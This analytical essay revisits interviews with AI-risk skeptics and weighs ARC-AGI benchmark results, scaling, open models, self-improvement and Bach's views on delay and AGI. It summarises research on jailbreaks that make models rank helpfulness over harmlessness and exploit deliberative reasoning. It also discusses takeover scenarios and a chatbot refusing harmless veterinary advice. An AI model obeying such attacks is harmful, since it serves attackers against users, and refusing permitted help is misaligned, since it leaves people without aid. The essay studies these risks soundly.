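AI has reached human level on the ARC puzzles Millière named, and then on harder ones. ARC-AGI-2 has the same kind of puzzle, and at least two ordinary people solved each task. When Chollet and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 on it in May 2025, the model scored 3%. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into small interactive worlds without explaining the rules or the goal.

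The lower half of the table supports a more skeptical reading. Inkling 2 Small comes within two points of the leaders on ARC-AGI-1, the test Millière chose, but fails almost completely in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar worlds. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it seemed in 2022. The leaders do well on all three versions, however, so the failure can't be a fixed limit of the technology. Millière's condition also requires human-level results on Winoground and every BIG-bench task.

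ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to the problem of distant consequences, since a player has to explore before it knows what counts as success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model worked out the rules of each world and wrote them down in its own shorthand. This looks more like the planning Shah had in mind than like learning from thousands of deaths in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

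Richards's condition is much further from being met. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were still pointing out failures in GPT-6.2 Astra in the month it scored 100%. People who look hard for odd behavior have also found plenty of it. In his 2025 paper, Millière cites research in which larger models resisted malicious prompts no better than smaller ones. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 did better than an ordinary model but still failed to block 28% of the attacks in one set of tests.

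A LessWrong reader replied to Richards that an AI could speed up research, or even take over the world, while still making occasional bizarre mistakes. It would be better than us at some things and worse at others, and some of our failings would look just as odd to it. A commenter on the EA Forum suggested a quiz in which people guess whether a human or an AI made a given mistake, but admitted that the human mistakes might be less silly.

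I think few people would pass Richards's test themselves.

### Why the scores don't settle the dispute over scale

Both men asked to see models succeed through scale with little or no other change, but the leading models of 2026 have changed in other ways. They are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists them separately from "base" language models, which answer in one go. ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems a new technology on a par with the invention of large language models.

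These models can't prove Richards wrong by his strict wording, because their developers changed how they train them. His prediction of another step change also looks right, although the change was largely in training and he had expected it in architecture. Millière's wording makes him easier to prove wrong, because he asked for minimal changes to the architecture, and a transformer that has learned to reason step by step can still be a transformer. But he also said that massive models should be enough, so he has some grounds to object.

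Someone who believes in scaling could fairly answer that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are more ways to use computing power, but this broadens "scaling" to include much of what Richards and Millière said was missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead distinguished scaling from research. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

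Even the software around a model can make a large difference to its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same model scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests, so its size doesn't explain the 37-point difference. Small systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% with a system that anyone can run offline, up from 24.03% for the previous winner.

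OpenAI has not published enough about how Astra works for outsiders to separate these causes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the model impressive and felt vindicated by its use of explicit symbolic rules, which he had long said AI would need. He regards its robustness as the key unknown and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The dispute over scale now matters less to the argument for existential risk than it did in 2022. The first step of that argument requires very capable general systems, whether they come from scale, new training methods or both. If researchers keep finding the missing ingredients, Richards and Millière could be wrong to take comfort from the limits of scaling, even if they are right about those limits.

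### Millière's later work on alignment

Millière has since turned to alignment. His 2025 paper won a prize from the American Philosophical Association, according to *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He argues in the paper that current methods produce only "shallow" alignment. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless by rewarding the responses that people prefer. This gives a model habits for familiar kinds of request, but it doesn't teach the model to think through conflicts between those norms. An attacker can therefore present a harmful request in a way that leads the model to put being helpful ahead of being harmless.

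People fall for similar tricks, but they can stop and ask which norm matters more in the situation. Millière wants AI systems to have that ability, preferably to a superhuman degree. He finds some promise in OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. But he shows that attackers can exploit the reasoning itself, and he says nobody yet knows how to solve the problem with an acceptable margin of safety.

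Millière still wrote in 2025 that the best language models raised no immediate concern about catastrophic or existential risk, and that they were far below the capabilities people associate with such risk. Like Richards, he mainly fears misuse. But he warns that if future models can discover dangerous knowledge in fields such as virology, a failure of alignment "may have catastrophic consequences". He adds that the record so far does not bode well for solving alignment before AI can do more serious harm.

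This is a real change of emphasis for someone who, in Trazzi's description, disregarded existential risk completely. He has not endorsed the scenario of an AI taking over, but he now supplies evidence for the worried side on the second step of the argument, because he thinks developers lack a reliable way to make even today's models behave as intended.

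## Practical experience and judgements of value: Considine, Schuhmann, Wallner and Bach

An AI can do well on tests and still be bad at a job. Breandan Considine talked with Trazzi about how programming contests differ from real software development. A contest problem is fully described, and the judges' tests show whether a program is correct. On a real project, programmers have to find out what people want and change code that others wrote without breaking whatever depends on it.

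Considine also doubted that an AI could easily take over the world. A takeover would be much more like the real project than the contest, because nobody would give the AI a specification and people would try to stop it. High contest scores are therefore weak evidence that an AI could manage a takeover, though they aren't evidence against it. AI has since moved from contests to ordinary development work.

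### Open models and fast exploits

Christoph Schuhmann's non-profit, LAION, built the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. When prominent researchers called for a pause in 2023, he told Smith, a journalist at the technology site Sifted, that legislating to slow AI down was "a lost battle because models will get more powerful anyway". He wanted governments to pay for a public AI supercomputer instead. In *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organization to coordinate large-scale AI research and work on its safety, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together.

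According to Heise's *Open-source AI*, Schuhmann thought it would be risky for humanity to rely on opaque products from a few corporations with monopoly positions. The article gives the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text and is known to reproduce biases. An open version of CLIP gives researchers more control over how they train their own models.

This is a good argument about who should control AI, but it leaves open whether AI would stay under anyone's control. Outsiders can study an open model for dangerous behavior, but they can also remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The CERN proposal also weakens the "lost battle" argument, because governments that can jointly run a supercomputer can cooperate on AI at least a little. Agreeing to build something is easier than agreeing to abstain, though, because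 every member can use what they build.

Emil Wallner is also "pro open source and acceleration", as Trazzi puts it in the chapter titles of their 2024 episode. But Wallner came to accept that AI could enable exploits that spread quickly, a concern that bears directly on open source. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in other software to break into it. With an open model, attackers don't need a company's permission to look for such flaws. Defenders can use the same model, but they have to repair every machine because attackers need only one that was missed. Wallner's concession was about misuse, which Richards also feared, and it doesn't require believing that an AI would ever act against its users.

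### Does self-improvement run into diminishing returns?

In his titles, Trazzi describes Wallner as "not scared of recursive self-improvement" and "bearish" on the idea that it could now happen without diminishing returns. Returns diminish when each round of improvement adds less than the one before. Suppose an AI builds a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, and every later round adds half as much as the last. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which total less than 20 points however many rounds there are. If each round instead adds nine-tenths as much as the last, the total approaches 100 points.

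Returns diminish in both cases, but the second AI ends up five times as far ahead of where it started. So even if Wallner is right about diminishing returns, the process could still produce something dangerous. The length of each round also matters, because people have less chance to respond if rounds take weeks instead of years.

One question in the interview was whether a faster Wallner could take over the world. The question is useful because it doesn't assume that AI will keep getting more intelligent. A company could run thousands of copies of an AI exactly as able as Wallner, all working day and night, even if nobody could make a smarter version.

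Progress can also slow down for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions to learn from its failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. AI research has less of this problem because so much of it happens on computers, but a large training run still takes time and money.

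To find out whether research is yielding diminishing returns, a lab would have to compare the human and machine effort behind successive gains of the same size, and separate out the effect of extra computing power. Measuring the share of research done by AI isn't enough, because that share could keep growing while each new discovery became harder to make. Nor is a steady pace of progress enough, since AI might be contributing little, or contributing a lot while the remaining problems get harder.

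Wallner and Trazzi also discussed whether anyone should build guardrails before such evidence exists. Once Wallner had taken over as interviewer, he asked what Trazzi would do as head of OpenAI. One chapter title from this part of the conversation is "priors are unscientific". A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence that bears on it, and nobody can check a prior of 10% for a catastrophe that has never happened. But waiting for evidence also depends on a prior, that the evidence will probably arrive before the danger does. According to another chapter title, Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was two years early. If people who build with AI for a living can be surprised by two years, waiting is riskier than it seems.

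### Bach on civilization without AI

Joscha Bach's case for AI starts from pessimism about humanity's future without it. "Per default, we are dead," he told Trazzi in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. He compared people to locusts, which are normally harmless grasshoppers but sometimes start breeding and eating as fast as they can. Once enough do it, the others have to join in, and all end up worse off. Bach thinks humanity is stuck in the same way, because a country that lived more sustainably would be overtaken by others that didn't.

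He meant the end of a technological civilization that lives in peace with plenty of food and resources, not necessarily extinction. He granted that living conditions are better than at other times in history and still improving, but doubted that the trend would last. Since the Second World War, he said, the world has changed faster than people could forecast, so its elites no longer have real plans for the future. AGI might change that, because anyone deciding what to buy or how to run a business could ask an AI about the consequences, given everything else happening on the planet.

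The locusts' problem is rivalry rather than ignorance, so better forecasts would not solve it. Even a locust that understood the situation perfectly would have a reason to eat before the others did. The usual remedy is regulation, which Bach distrusts for AI but accepts on the roads. Later in the interview, he explains that he pays taxes for police officers who may fine him for speeding, because everyone gets where they are going sooner when someone enforces a limit.

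Trazzi asked how likely it was that half the people now alive would die within 50 years from causes other than AI. He evidently meant in a catastrophe, since old age alone would kill nearly that many. Bach said he couldn't put any numbers on it because too many factors interact, and gave climate change as an example. He claimed that capturing a coal plant's carbon takes more energy than burning the coal supplied, which greatly overstates the energy needed. He thought people might instead sink forests in the deep ocean or cool the planet with aerosols, if they could agree to do it. Trazzi accepted that climate change could do lasting harm, but he saw AI as the main danger and thought the case for everyone dying by default had to be much stronger than that.

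The missing number matters because Bach's argument depends on comparing two risks. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points. If a collapse of civilization would be equally bad, the delay is a mistake only if it adds more than two points to the chance of a collapse that AGI would have prevented. Bach may be right that civilization is fragile, but that doesn't establish whether the added risk is above or below two points.

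### Bach on delay and regulation

Bach asked, "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" He said that if people had slowed down research on cars, they would have arrived later and been worse. If the internet had needed approval in advance, it might never have got past teletext. Instead, lawmakers dealt with abuses such as child pornography as they appeared, which he thinks has worked fairly well. He allowed that AI might be the first technology for which this approach fails, but he would find that "somewhat surprising".

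This argument takes an outside view, and it assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from, as car crashes are. Losing control of a superintelligence might not be. Trazzi offered the Cuban missile crisis as a counterexample, when holding back was clearly a good idea. Bach replied that nobody then was postponing a war they wanted.

Bach has a better argument against a lasting ban. The powers that limited the spread of nuclear weapons already had their own, and Ukraine gave up those on its soil in return for assurances that didn't protect it. No major power will want to be without AGI if a rival might have it. He also suspected in 2023 that someone could build AGI by combining a hundred copies of existing language models. A ban might therefore have to cover technology already in use, perhaps by outlawing powerful chips. Researchers might then look for methods that need less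 computing power, which could be even more dangerous.

Trazzi agreed that a complete stop was impossible but thought some slowing down would be good. Bach disagreed and said that AI research was "still too slow". He considered AGI almost inevitable, yet he also warned that another AI winter, a long slump in interest and funding, might end humanity's last chance to build it. That winter hasn't come, but if a slump could prevent AGI, then slowing AI down is possible. He could answer that a slump would hit everyone at once, whereas a treaty requires rivals to trust each other.

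Trazzi also tried to find a situation in which Bach would accept a delay. He imagined the year 2030, with a thousand people living on Mars and parents able to edit their children's genomes, so that humanity looked less fragile. Bach asked whether an AI might have better opinions about this than people do. Trazzi noted that when an AI can give better advice than Bach on whether to slow down, there may not be much time left to act on it.

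Bach thinks many AI regulations could be beneficial, though he didn't see how anyone could enact good ones at the time. If he were president of the United States, he would require every new law to come with a measure of success and to lapse if it missed its target. He had in mind things like Europe's cookie banners, which he considers useless. This requirement would work badly for a law meant to prevent extinction, because there would be nothing to measure while the law was working.

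He also wants companies to have a "green team" that asks what people lose when a company prevents something, alongside the red team that looks for ways a product could do harm. His example is a man whose vets couldn't work out what was wrong with his dog. ChatGPT suggested a diagnosis, a vet agreed, and the dog lived. Bach complained that the chatbot would now refuse to give medical advice, even for a dog.

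### The reply to Connor Leahy

In their earlier debate, Leahy had told Bach that a fully aligned AGI in everyone's pocket would be wonderful, but that someone has to work out how to make one. If nobody does, "you die, Joscha, you die". Bach told Trazzi that he expected to die within about 30 years anyway, and that AGI gave him at least a chance of living longer.

That is a poor answer to a warning about extinction. When one person dies of old age, their children and everyone else live on, and Bach himself says becoming a parent taught him that his life's purpose was to take part in a family line. Trazzi had already called it weird to argue that we needn't care about all humans because each of them dies. Bach denied arguing this. He meant that consciousness is more general than the human animal and could exist in other forms.

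He concedes a great deal in the rest of his reply to Leahy. He agrees that good AGI won't happen by magic. He says the field lacks people working on AI that can share purposes with us, and he calls this work the most important AI safety research in the world. He would start with something small, about as capable as a cat, under safety protocols like those in biotechnology.

Elsewhere in the interview, Bach compares current AI systems to golems, which follow whatever script someone puts under their tongue. If the script is wrong, people might have difficulty stopping them. He worries that AGI will emerge amid fighting between people and other AIs, before it can understand whether it should cooperate with us. He considers it possible, though "not super likely", that AGI will deliberately wipe out humanity. His support for safety protocols also suggests that he accepts the danger, but he disputes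 that slowing down would make things safer.

### The value of mindchildren

Bach also disagrees with Leahy about what would count as a loss. When Trazzi asked whether he would let his wife and children die so that a thousand AGIs could exist, Bach answered with a story about bacteria. Before photosynthesis, he said, life on Earth was mostly simple films of microbes. A microbe able to foresee photosynthesis might have wanted to delay it for a few billion years, because it would displace many of its kind. But without photosynthesis there would have been no animals or people. Bach thinks AGI could be a step of the same size.

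Trazzi liked the analogy, but said that a microbe that faced a 90% chance of killing everyone by pressing the button wouldn't press it. His reply separates values from facts, since two people could agree that conscious machines would be a great addition to the universe and still disagree about pressing the button because only one of them thinks it will probably work. Bach didn't give his own odds, and went on to talk about the intelligent forest in *The Lord of the Rings*.

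Bach also differs from most alignment researchers in wanting to align AI with the agent that plays "the longest game" rather than with people, whom he calls transient and egotistical. He explains the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects questioned separately each do better by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. If they expect to face the same choice repeatedly, without end, they can do better by cooperating. Bach thinks an AI that reasons over a long enough future could work out that it should cooperate with us. The argument requires that the AI still has something to gain from us in later rounds, and a much more powerful AI might not.

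Bach was more cautious than the transcript's chapter title suggests about whether artificial "mindchildren" matter as much as actual children. Trazzi read out a tweet in which Bach had written that he wanted our mindchildren to live even more than he wanted to avoid death himself, and asked whether he cared about them more than about his own children. Bach said that he cared about all his children, and it was Trazzi who added the word "equally". Asked later whether he would die so that one conscious AI could live, Bach said that it depended on the AI.

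Bach's everyday values are more conventional. Trazzi offered him $10 to let someone kill his dog, with the whole family's memory of the dog erased afterward, and Bach refused. Trazzi remarked that Bach had ended up with values close to Leahy's, such as caring for family and friends.

Even someone who shares Bach's hopes for artificial minds could want to slow down. Human extinction is usually defined as an existential catastrophe whoever comes next, but for Bach a great deal depends on whether our successors are conscious, and he calls a future without conscious AI the biggest danger. He also thinks people can misjudge whether an AI is conscious. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, decided that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and Bach says Lemoine mistook a simulation for the real thing. If an engineer can make that mistake about a chatbot, people could hand the planet to something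 that only talks as if it were conscious, so it would make sense to learn how to tell the difference first.

### His timelines and his chance of doom

Near the end, Trazzi asked Bach listeners' questions. Bach said AGI could arrive any day or take 80 years, though he leaned towards the next few years and was open to the argument that existing systems already qualified. This range is too wide to be contradicted by anything that has happened by late 2026.

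Asked for his probability of doom, Bach said that in the physical universe it is one, given enough time. Trazzi tried to narrow the question to the next hundred years, but Bach wasn't sure this made a difference, because even in the best case we gradually evolve into something we no longer care about. He doesn't consider that outcome bad, so his answer can't be compared with the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers. He once described himself on Twitter as a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". He explained to Trazzi that he expects minds smarter than ours to take over many of the decisions people make now, and to decide better.
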